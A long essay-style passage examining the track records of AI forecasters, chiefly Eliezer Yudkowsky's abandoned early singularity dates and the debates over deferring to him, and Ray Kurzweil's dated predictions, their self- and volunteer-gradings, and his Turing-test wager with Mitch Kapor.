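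The fourth reason is that people gave dates in answer to different questions. Someone wondering about a pension wants to know the latest date by which the singularity will have happened, while someone with things to do before it happens wants to know the earliest date on which it might. The same person could consistently answer 2035 to the first question and 2008 to the second on the same day. So some of the movement that Fehlinger noticed was not a change of belief.

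The first reason mattered most to the institute. Yudkowsky wrote in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* that much of the plan had become obsolete since the institute's founding in July 2000. He thought an AI industry might not be needed after all, because a private research team could design the seed AI in three stages.

### The institute's range

In 2001, the Singularity Institute wrote that its "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" (quoted by Garfinkel). In the same paragraph, the Institute called this "only a guess".

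Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside the range. That makes the range a fairly confident forecast, even though the institute hedged it. Its expiry in 2020 matters more than the expiry of a simple guess would, because he had already added five years to the end to allow for error.

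In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" a date but had a target of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. The institute hoped to finish in about 2008. He never received the money, so the 2005 target was never tested. The technology writer Kevin Kelly nevertheless listed him under 2005 in a table of forecasters.

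These dates were typical among singularitarians. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* reported that the dates they gave all fell between the time of its writing and about 2030, and that the earliest predictions of a hard takeoff were for 2005 to 2010.

| Written | What Yudkowsky or the institute expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | Singularity, most probable year | 2008 |
| October 1997 | Singularity, latest date | 2025 |
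| About 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology | No later than 2010 |
| 1999 | Nanotechnological war | Before 2015 |
| 1999 | Seed AI, most realistic date | 2020 |
| 1999 to 2000 | Seed AI, target | 2010, preferably 2005 |
| 2001 | Institute's AI surpasses people | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |

All these dates have passed.

### Giving up the dates

Yudkowsky dropped his forecasts years before most of them came due. The best evidence is the May 2006 message in which he complained that nobody could stop people predicting when AI would arrive. He added that he had only learned of the research on heuristics and biases, the systematic errors in human judgement, in 2003. As a result, he wrote, "I had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over."

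One of those errors is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that it contains. In 1982, psychologists asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations completely in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone. Yudkowsky used the study to criticise Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, but it applies just as well to the institute's 2001 forecast. The forecast required both that AI surpass people by 2020 and that a particular small team build it.

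Yudkowsky wrote this two years before 2008 and fourteen before 2020, so he can't have been making excuses for a failed prediction. He may have misremembered the year he changed his mind, but he had certainly changed it by May 2006. This makes him different from every leader in the studies of failed prophecy. Miller, for example, admitted his error after the Great Disappointment, while Yudkowsky gave up his dates before they passed because he no longer trusted how he had reached them.

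Yudkowsky had a second reason to stop racing. His early plan assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be moral. In December 1998 he argued on the Extropians list that it would be good to let a superintelligence choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally. In the same exchange Yudkowsky said that after billions of years, the chance of success mattered more than a delay of a few hundred. By about 2003 he had stopped assuming that intelligence brings morality. The 2010 target had made sense only if finishing first would save everyone, and he came to think that a seed AI built in haste would probably kill everyone instead.

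He abandoned the years he had predicted but kept the idea that had made them seem plausible, that a small team could build AI. In a 2005 advertisement for programmers, which Garfinkel quotes, he wrote that the institute's new theory of AI might let the project succeed with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. In a debate with Hanson in 2008, the year he had once thought most probable, he still said AI would probably come from a few programmers with deep insights and "a brain in a box in a basement".

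In September 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his mistakes, with titles such as *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. They total about 20,000 words and mainly explain why he took so long to see that AI could be dangerous. In a notice on his website, he goes further and tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. The notice covers every forecast in the table, but it doesn't identify which were unreasonable at the time or explain why.

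In the following years the institute stopped presenting its work as a race against a date. Bensinger recalled that when he joined, the usual summary was that the risk was high because making AI safe would take a long time, not because AGI was imminent. He believes Yudkowsky's timelines in 2010 or 2014 would have been longer than those of most others worried about AI risk. The institute also began to study other people's forecasts. Two of its contributors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, assembled the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used in their research on AI predictions.

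People gradually forgot the old dates. A LessWrong reader later thought it unlikely that Yudkowsky had ever named 2005, and someone had to produce the quotation showing that he had.

### Moravec's 2010, replayed in 2021

In 2021, a year after the institute's range ended, Yudkowsky published an essay against forecasting AI from the size of the brain. Most of it is imaginary conversations. In the earliest, set in 1988, a version of Yudkowsky with his later views argues with Moravec about *Mind Children*.

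Moravec had studied how much computing the retina does and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave about ten trillion operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing power and found that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. The Moravec of the dialogue adds that even if he had made two tenfold errors in the same direction, the date would move by only about seven years.

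Japan's Earth Simulator passed ten trillion operations a second in 2002, six years before the 2008 date given in Yudkowsky's essay. Strong AI did not follow in 2002, 2008 or 2010.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date of AGI depends on the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge about how to build a mind, and how much computing power an AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they have no good way to plot the second and know almost nothing about the third. A forecast that gets computing power exactly right can still be decades out because of the other two. He compares Moravec's method to noticing that the brain runs on about 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see at once that brains and computers use energy too differently for that to work, and he argues that they use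 computation just as differently.

Moravec can reply that his figure is still informative, because evolution produced intelligence with that much computing power and no foresight, so engineers shouldn't need vastly more. Yudkowsky answers that by this reasoning, the supercomputers of the day should already have been as agile and sharp-sighted as spiders. This is a good objection to treating 2010 as the middle of a forecast. It doesn't make hardware irrelevant, because Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some minimum amount of computation and denies only that anyone knows what that minimum is.

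The criticism also applies to his own early forecasts. His 1997 calculation began with a date he attributed to Moravec, so he was extrapolating from the results of a method he later rejected. In 2001 he brought his date forward partly because neurons are slow. He still makes that argument in the 2021 essay, but he concludes only that an AGI could use less computing power than a brain, and he gives no year.

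Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and suggested that the early forecasts deserved a mention. Yudkowsky put the suggestion into the dialogue and quoted his own 1999 dates, 2020 for seed AI and "before 2015" for nanowar, as the work of "a certain teenaged futurist". An imaginary critic complains that the teenager gave no probabilities. Yudkowsky replies that hardly anyone did in 1999, and that the teenager had at least let himself be "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed". He refuses to argue that because he failed at 19, nobody else can succeed. Yudkowsky admits his error, but indirectly, and few readers who didn't already know the story would have recognised him as the teenager.

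### Garfinkel's case against deference

By 2022 Yudkowsky's forecasts were influential again. That April he published an essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", in which he treated humanity's destruction by AI as almost certain. It alarmed many people, especially newcomers to the AI risk community. It drew a reply on 19 June from Garfinkel, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

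He thought that people who could not judge the arguments themselves should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had studied the subject for a long time, though he did not tell people to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments. He supported his view with six examples, which he described as cherry-picked. The two he considered fairly clear were the nanotechnology forecast and the forecast that the institute's team could build AGI by about 2010. He also mentioned Flare, a programming language the institute announced in 2001, whose designers expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

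Garfinkel's most important example was the nanotechnology forecast, because it resembles the later one about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky predicted that a new technology would probably kill everyone soon, held this view far more strongly than other informed people, and devoted years of work to it. The nanotechnology prediction failed, and Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly explained what he learned from that failure. In Garfinkel's reading, the 2008 essays discussed the neglect of AI safety but not the overconfident technological forecasts.

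Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, compared this to digging up someone's high-school essays. He himself had believed at school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Yudkowsky had been about 20 when he held these views, had since disavowed them many times, and had called the 2001 forecast a guess. Habryka read "2005 to 2020" as a range with a 70% chance of being right, and thought it was not crazy in 2000 to expect AGI by 2020.

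Garfinkel answered that schoolchildren with odd opinions do not normally found an organisation and spend years acting on them. Bensinger agreed that this was unusual but counted it in Yudkowsky's favour, since he thought it worse to hold an alarming belief and do nothing about it. Both may be right, because acting on a belief shows sincerity and courage and also shows how confident the person was, which is what Garfinkel was trying to measure.

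Another commenter pointed out that someone who disavows a prediction has still made it. Habryka agreed but thought the disavowal still mattered. He would trust Yudkowsky less if Yudkowsky had said that he was merely unlucky and would reason the same way again. Yudkowsky's May 2006 message counts in his favor, because in it he said he had thrown out all his earlier futurism, sixteen years before Garfinkel asked for such an admission. But the admission is only one sentence and mentions neither nanotechnology nor 2008.

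### A pioneer's record

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the standard itself. He argued that people who open up a new field make big claims, some of which will be wrong, so a mixed track record is unavoidable. In his view, most experts have a cleaner record only because they never predicted anything important. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, and suggested correcting for this while still giving his view of the problem a good deal of weight.

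Garfinkel thought that confused originality with accuracy, since a pioneer can be the first to notice a danger and still be badly wrong about its size. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, showed why the size matters. Someone who believes that AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone will value preventing a deadly pandemic at only a ten-thousandth of what they otherwise would, because AI would almost certainly destroy the world anyway, while a chance below 50% reduces that value by less than half.

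Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, considered Flare ludicrous even at the time but thought Garfinkel had missed the main evidence, which was that experts had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky. Almost nobody took the danger of AI seriously in the 1990s, and by 2022 whole institutions were working on it. Garfinkel replied by imagining someone who in 2020 had given a 50% chance of full nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their own estimates, though not nearly to 50%. Garfinkel argued that the early warning was useful but that this did not make 50% a reasonable figure.

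A later commenter defended even the failed 2020 date, arguing that in 1999 most people would have called a seed AI in 2020 ridiculous, and a few might have given it a 1% chance in the late 2020s. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, Yudkowsky's 2020 date will have been ten years out, while a forecast of 2070 made in the same year would have been forty years out. This is a fair way to compare forecasters, but it favours only one of his dates, since 2008 would be 22 years out, and it doesn't defend the nanotechnology forecast.

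Survival is evidence against a forecast of human extinction, because people are more likely to survive if the forecast is false. One commenter had objected that if Yudkowsky had been right about nanotechnology, nobody would be alive to say so, and survivors will always find that he was wrong. That argument would excuse any failed prediction of extinction. Another commenter replied with a hypothetical in which terrorists have tied you up with a friend, who is sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. Twelve hours later you are both alive. He then says that the light fixture is probably a bomb too, and you would be foolish to believe him. The first commenter conceded the point.

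Yudkowsky had no time to review the essay before it appeared. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky denies having a general tendency towards alarmism. Bensinger thought that two alarms, about nanotechnology and AI, were too few to show such a tendency, and that it was reasonable to worry about both technologies. But he called the 2001 belief that the institute's very first idea would lead to AGI "very dumb".

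Garfinkel later wrote that his post had not properly supported its main claim, because he had not weighed the failed forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience and original ideas. He still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The evidence supports this for the years up to 2001. Whether the bias lasted depends on whether Yudkowsky corrected the causes of his errors, and he did so only in part. He stopped trusting detailed stories about the future and stopped assuming that clever machines would be kind, but in 2008 he still expected a small team with little computing power to succeed. AI has since advanced mainly through huge amounts of computing power and data. Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky on much else, agreed that he had underestimated how much computing power AGI would probably need.

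Yudkowsky has become reluctant to give dates. In a passage quoted by another commenter, he wrote, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and said he avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared it would make them stupider. This keeps him from repeating his 1997 mistake, but it also leaves other people with less to check. The thread includes one exception, his statement that AGI would arrive well before 2050.

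## Ray Kurzweil: milestones for 2009, 2019 and 2029

Ray Kurzweil, unlike Yudkowsky, has always been willing to name years. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made hundreds of separate predictions in his descriptions of life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After 2009, he graded his predictions for that year and judged 86% correct or nearly so. Volunteers who graded the same predictions for an Oxford researcher put the figure at 42%, and a later group gave his 2019 predictions much lower marks. Kurzweil's most famous date, 2029 for a machine as intelligent as a person, has not changed since 1999.

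Kurzweil was already a successful engineer when he began making forecasts. He invented the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, used it to build a reading machine for blind people, and later developed commercial speech recognition.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil began studying technological trends in about 1980 because he thought most inventions failed by coming too early or too late, and he wanted to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. The pattern he found became his *law of accelerating returns*. Kurzweil (2010) defines it in *How My Predictions Are Faring* as the claim that the price, performance and capacity of information technology improve exponentially along a predictable path, which wars and recessions do not disturb.

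His main example is the amount of computing a dollar buys, which he traces back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. Moore's law covers only the latest part of this curve, the era of the silicon chip. Kurzweil agrees with Finney that growth in a single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that another technology then takes over, and that the successive S-curves together form a single exponential. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, they had a strong reason to develop transistors, which started a new S-curve.

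Kurzweil also thinks the growth rate rises, because engineers use each generation of technology to design the next. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled about every three years early in the twentieth century and about every year by its end.

Kurzweil turned this curve into a list of predictions in two steps. He first worked out what hardware would be available. He estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, or 20 petaflops, and expected a top supercomputer to reach that speed by 2009 and a $1,000 computer to reach it in about 2019. By 2029, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a thousand brains, since ten yearly doublings multiply power by 1,024. He then imagined what people would do with such machines in schools, hospitals, armies and the arts. This second step relied on his own judgement, because the curve doesn't show whether anyone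 will want a particular product.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law by asking whether it would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. In the 1999 book, the law covers the evolution of life and all technology, including computing. But a few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. A law that fixes the pace of such events conflicts with what biologists and historians believe, so the three researchers considered it more of a literary device than a scientific theory. They found the narrower claim about computing much more plausible, because they could think of few ways technological civilisation could have continued for the previous fifty years without exponential improvement in computers.

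Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies, so if a technology fails to improve exponentially, a defender of the law can always say that it has not become an information technology yet. When critics joked that razors had gone from one blade to two to four and asked where the eight-blade razors were, he answered that razors were "not (yet) an information technology". He does count medicine as one, because scientists can now read the genome.

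### Kurzweil grades his own list

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist who worked for the Singularity Institute in those years, wrote on his blog that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reported the reply in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil counted 89 predictions as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, which together make 94% of the total. He counted 3 as partially correct, 2 as about ten years off, and 1, which he said had been tongue in cheek, as just wrong.

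Kurzweil then published the prediction-by-prediction grading he had promised. It is dated October 2010 but mentions a product that Samsung announced that December. He now divided his forecast for 2009 into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, for a score of 127 out of 147, or 86%. His score had fallen by eight percentage points, mostly because the number of partially correct predictions had risen from 3 to 17.

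Kurzweil says he made the predictions by decade, so one that comes true a year or two after 2009 should still count as "essentially correct". He argues that his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries, or that what he predicts will never happen, but never that he is a few years out. In a film he was making at the time, an AI called Ramona fails a test of human-level conversation in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that he would lose his bet in that case, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

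Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", and even at the end of 2010 the fastest machine, China's Tianhe-1A, had only about an eighth of that speed. Kurzweil answered that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, for 2012. The critic considered the error enormous because he measured it in speed, while Kurzweil measured it in time and considered it minor. If computing power doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is a delay of three years.

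Allowing extra time for a prediction to come true is fair when judging whether Kurzweil or a sceptic understood where technology was going. It is less fair given that he began forecasting to time his inventions, because a company that depends on cheap speech translation can go bankrupt during a three-year delay. Rennie pointed out that if most inventions fail because of bad timing, anyone who launched a product based on Kurzweil's dates could have been in trouble.

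The rule added little to Kurzweil's high score, though, since he would still have got 78% without the 12 essentially correct predictions. The score depends much more on how he interpreted his own predictions. For example, he had predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He acknowledged that they did not, but marked the prediction partially correct because dictation software existed and was becoming popular. He gave the same mark to his prediction that computers that people could talk to would be "ubiquitous", though he said they probably would not be for several more years.

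### Three disputed predictions

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marked this prediction correct. His evidence included running shoes with a microprocessor in the sole, hearing aids, music players clipped to sleeves, and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also cited a research firm's estimate that 500 million processors had gone into wearable products in 2009. He argued that "personal computer" should mean any computer that serves an individual, not only the machines sold under that name.

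The shoes and hearing aids have computers embedded in them, but a phone in a jacket pocket is not embedded in the jacket. Readers who take "embedded" literally and think of a personal computer as people did in 1999 will mark the prediction false, while those who stretch both terms will mark it true. Stretching them makes the prediction less impressive, as Rennie showed with a similar statement. In 2005 Kurzweil told a conference that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Rennie replied that if smartphones and other small devices count as the computer disappearing, it had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, and much of his audience may have had the replacements in their pockets.

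A second prediction was that people would use displays built into glasses, with a tiny laser projecting images onto their retinas. Kurzweil has a better case here, because the book did not say how many people would use them. He wrote that some US Army units had used retinal displays for several years and that Japanese companies such as Brother and NEC already made wearable displays for consumers. Critics called the prediction false because hardly anyone they knew wore such glasses. They read the list as a description of ordinary life in 2009, which is how the book presents it, and by that standard the prediction was wrong, although it was literally true.

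Kurzweil therefore benefited from a loose reading of the sentence about clothing and a strict reading of the one about glasses. Rennie noticed that Kurzweil had complained about "myopic interpretations" of his words, even though his own defences often depended on the exact wording of a prediction.

The third prediction was that people who spoke different languages would commonly use telephones that translated for them. Kurzweil conceded that nobody could buy one as of June 2009, although he also mentions an Arabic translator for phones that came out that month. Jibbigo, an application that translated speech between Spanish and English, followed in October. By December, he wrote, translation applications were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. He argued that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous, though he acknowledged that people could dispute how common the applications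 were.

Even by Kurzweil's account, the technology had been on sale for only about half a year when his deadline came. Many people may have downloaded an app by then without using it in conversation. The prediction probably came true later. A LessWrong reader looking back in 2020 thought people had started using translation apps in ordinary conversation only within the previous few years, which would make Kurzweil's prediction nearly ten years too early.

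Much of the disagreement is about what "common" means. One of the volunteers' readers suggested that Kurzweil calls a thing common once it is on sale, regardless of its price or how few people own it. Most people would call it common only after seeing it around them.

Rennie also found a prediction that Kurzweil had made and disowned in the same book. In the main text, Kurzweil suggested that drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply would help reduce cancer. In an imaginary conversation elsewhere, a woman from the future tells him he was too cautious, because these and similar treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. Readers would have remembered the conversation if the woman's claim had come true, and since it did not, Kurzweil could point to his reply.

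### Outside grading of the 2009 list

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the gradings he found online. He picked ten of the predictions for 2009 at random and judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, but could not classify the tenth. Since one person's opinion is unreliable, he then appealed for volunteers to grade predictions.

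In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) reported how nine volunteers judged Kurzweil's forecast. He split it into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. They marked each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they could not decide. Like Kurzweil, Armstrong was flexible about the date, and he let the volunteers accept anything that had come true by 2011. He told them to consider whether a prediction would have helped someone in 1999 plan for the future, not whether it sounded impressive in hindsight.

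The nine volunteers made 531 judgements. They marked 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false and 172 false, and could not decide on the other 58. Armstrong reported this as 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false.

Malo Bourgon, who later became MIRI's chief executive, organised a separate grading on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good deeds. Those volunteers rated only 30% of the statements true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong and his co-authors gave these results less weight because Bourgon had not randomised the order of the statements or kept the graders from knowing one another's answers.

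| Who graded | List | Wholly or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wholly or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The decade rule can't explain the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the nine volunteers', because they allowed nearly as much delay as he did. There is some reason to suspect both that he was too generous and that they were too harsh. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not know about recent products and so would mark true predictions false. One reader proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many marks they changed, which would have been a good test of his complaint that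 critics didn't know the current situation.

The study was also small. Each statement received about three judgements on average, and one volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, judged all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of all judgements. But giving every volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

The percentage of predictions that come true depends partly on how a forecaster or a grader divides up the text, and adding more graders does not fix this. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the pair even though intelligent roads did not exist. Many of his predictions also depend on the same trend. Another reader pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions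 about computer speed in a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would turn out right or wrong together.

Nobody knows what a good score would have been, since a forecaster can get 100% by predicting only the obvious. Armstrong and his co-authors thought 42% was impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil had written, for instance, that people would harvest the spare power of computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. But the researchers had no other forecaster's list from 1999 to compare with his. One reader proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's future predictions they agreed with, then checking ten years later whether he had done better. Another remembered marking which predictions seemed right in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school, and offered to look for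 the book at home.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the results supported Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential progress in computing and showed that he had some talent for guessing its effects on society. They were less impressed by his grading, which suggested to them that he did not learn much from feedback, and they advised readers to pay more attention to the model than to his personal judgement. This advice seems right for hardware, where the supercomputer forecast came true three years late. It is less useful for the second step of his method, predicting what people will do with the hardware, because the model does not cover that.

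Many of these critics belonged to the movement that Kurzweil had helped to make famous. Anissimov and Bourgon both worked for the institute that Yudkowsky founded, and Yudkowsky himself had criticised Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). They all believed that machines could surpass human intelligence, but they wanted better forecasts of when. Anissimov thought Kurzweil's reputation would gain from a plain admission of error, and wrote, "So far, I haven't seen Kurzweil straight-up admit that he was wrong."

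### The 2019 list

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements and sent them to 46 volunteers. Replies came from 34 of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* group. Most of the 34 judged every statement, and together they made 3,078 judgements. This was about 29 per statement, nearly ten times as many as in 2013.

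The results were much worse for Kurzweil. The volunteers rated about half of the statements false and another 15% weakly false. They rated 12% true and another 12% weakly true.

The assessors all agreed on only five predictions, and they marked all five false. These included predictions about virtual reality. By 2019, phone calls were supposed to routinely include three-dimensional images, and people would often prefer a simulated form of touch even when their partner was in the next room. Kurzweil had also expected computer circuits to be built from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, but manufacturers still used silicon. He did best with a prediction that society would continue to have an underclass. His second-best prediction, more surprising for 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption but databases would still record almost everything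 they did.

The larger number of judgements makes these results more reliable than those of 2013, but the volunteers again came from a small community with strong opinions about the future, and they still disagreed a good deal. Their marks for a typical statement had a standard deviation of about one point on the five-point scale. Some statements also weren't really predictions. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which scientists had known for more than a century.

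Despite the low scores, Armstrong praised Kurzweil for having the courage to write down predictions with dates, and strongly suspected that most people's forecasts from 1999 would have done much worse. A LessWrong moderator thought the community had moved on from Kurzweil and would not have to answer for his predictions. The moderator still thought the exercise was useful, because the community was making its own predictions and could learn from Kurzweil's mistakes.

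### Right but late

Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he describes the future correctly but expects it too soon. On a futurist forum, people had argued that his predictions for 2009 described 2019 fairly accurately. Someone who believes this can say that his 2019 predictions did poorly because the graders checked them too early.

The idea that Kurzweil's predictions will come true late has two versions. In one, everything arrives ten years late, so the 2019 list should come true in 2029 and human-level AI should arrive in 2039. In the other, everything takes twice as long as he expected. Kurzweil was writing in 1999, so his predictions for 2009 would fit 2019, the 2019 list would come true in 2039, and human-level AI, which he expected in 2029, would arrive in 2059. A commenter on the 2020 results gave the first version a 15% chance of being right and the second 25%, leaving 60% for neither.

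Armstrong expected some predictions to be right, some premature and some wrong. He also noticed that most of them would stay true once they became true. If people start to wear computers, they will probably continue to, so the score for an old list tends to rise every year whether or not the forecaster had any insight. A list that looks good ten years late is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody has set a limit on how late a prediction can come true and still count.

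A few predictions can become true and then false again. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and meetings would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 but true by April 2020, because governments had closed schools and offices to slow the Covid-19 pandemic. One commenter pointed out that the technology had been good enough for about ten years, but people had preferred to meet in person. Better computers would not have made the prediction come true sooner.

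The delay also varies by subject. The reader who discussed translation applications in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated how quickly hardware and biology would change but had done much better with software, particularly speech recognition and neural networks. By late 2026, AI was solving famous problems in mathematics, while the convincing simulated touch Kurzweil expected for 2019 still did not exist. Adding ten years to all his dates, or doubling all the intervals, would have made his AI forecasts worse.

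### The wager with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has a formal test. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine, both of which try to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would pass by the deadline. If he is right, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Otherwise it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

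Kurzweil (2002) published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. A three-person committee, with one member for each side and one neutral member, chooses three judges and three human competitors. Each judge interviews the computer and the three human competitors by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. All the competitors may lie about themselves. None of the people involved may have enhanced their intelligence with machines, even by looking something up on a computer.

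The computer has to pass two tests:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four competitors from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

The second test is harder than it sounds. Even if the judges could not tell the computer from a person and ranked at random, the computer would pass only somewhat more than half of the time, because some real people would rank as more human by luck.

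The rules require at least three trials in each session, each with its own set of interviews, but do not say how many the computer must pass. A computer with a 60% chance of passing each of three trials would have about a 94% chance of passing the session if it needed only one success, and about a 22% chance if it needed all three. The committee may have to settle this, since it writes the detailed procedures.

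In 2014 Kurzweil rejected a claim that would have helped him win the bet. The organisers of a competition had announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by posing as a boy from Ukraine. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own conversation with Goostman and found the program lacking. He said he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed. He was stricter with Goostman than he had been with his own prediction of translating telephones.

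Language models have since made Kurzweil look much more likely to win the bet. In an experiment published in 2025, people held five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to act human. They chose the model as the human 73% of the time. The bet sets a much harder test, with two-hour interviews by judges whose only task is to expose the machine. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a computer would pass under the bet's terms before 2030, and by October 2025 they gave it an 85% chance.

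The computer may fail the test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In a discussion of the prediction-market question *AGI When?*, one participant argued that nobody would train an AI to lie well enough for long enough, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The computer would also need to hide its abilities, because a contestant that answers hard questions in every field within seconds is obviously a machine. The participant thought one of the two men might therefore concede. Kapor could do so if he became convinced that machines were clever enough to pass but companies had trained them to be honest.

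The bet is still open. The last session is due in 2029, and Kurzweil or a member of the committee can call an earlier one if they find the money for it.

### What Kurzweil says now

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his two main dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, a year he set in *The Singularity Is Near*. His singularity differs from Good's intelligence explosion in that he expects people to connect their brains to computers from the 2030s and become about a million times more intelligent by 2045. In an October 2024 interview, he rejected the idea of a sudden hard takeoff and predicted unbroken exponential growth. He also called 2029 conservative.

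Kurzweil has regularly repeated his prediction of AGI by 2029. TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a summary of an interview from 2025, describes the date as unchanged since 1999. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, "I still predict 2029", and disagreed with Elon Musk, who had predicted 2026. Kurzweil thought 2026 would bring many things that reminded people of AGI but would not convince them it had arrived. He thought 2027 or 2028 might convince them, and he expected general agreement by 2029. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still held to 2029.

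Kurzweil was once among the most optimistic forecasters, but he can now keep the same date and sound cautious beside the heads of AI companies, which has made his position more credible. If everyone must agree that a machine has reached human level, a few stubborn sceptics could prove him wrong in 2029. If he applies his rule about decades, he will still be essentially right if the machine arrives in 2033. Only his bet with Kapor has a fixed deadline and a procedure for deciding who won.

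Journalists often repeat the dates without the reasoning behind them. Orf (2026), in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a *Popular Mechanics* article, writes that Kurzweil expected AGI once computers could perform a trillion operations a second, which he predicted for 2029. Supercomputers had already passed that speed when his 1999 book came out, so it cannot be why he chose 2029.

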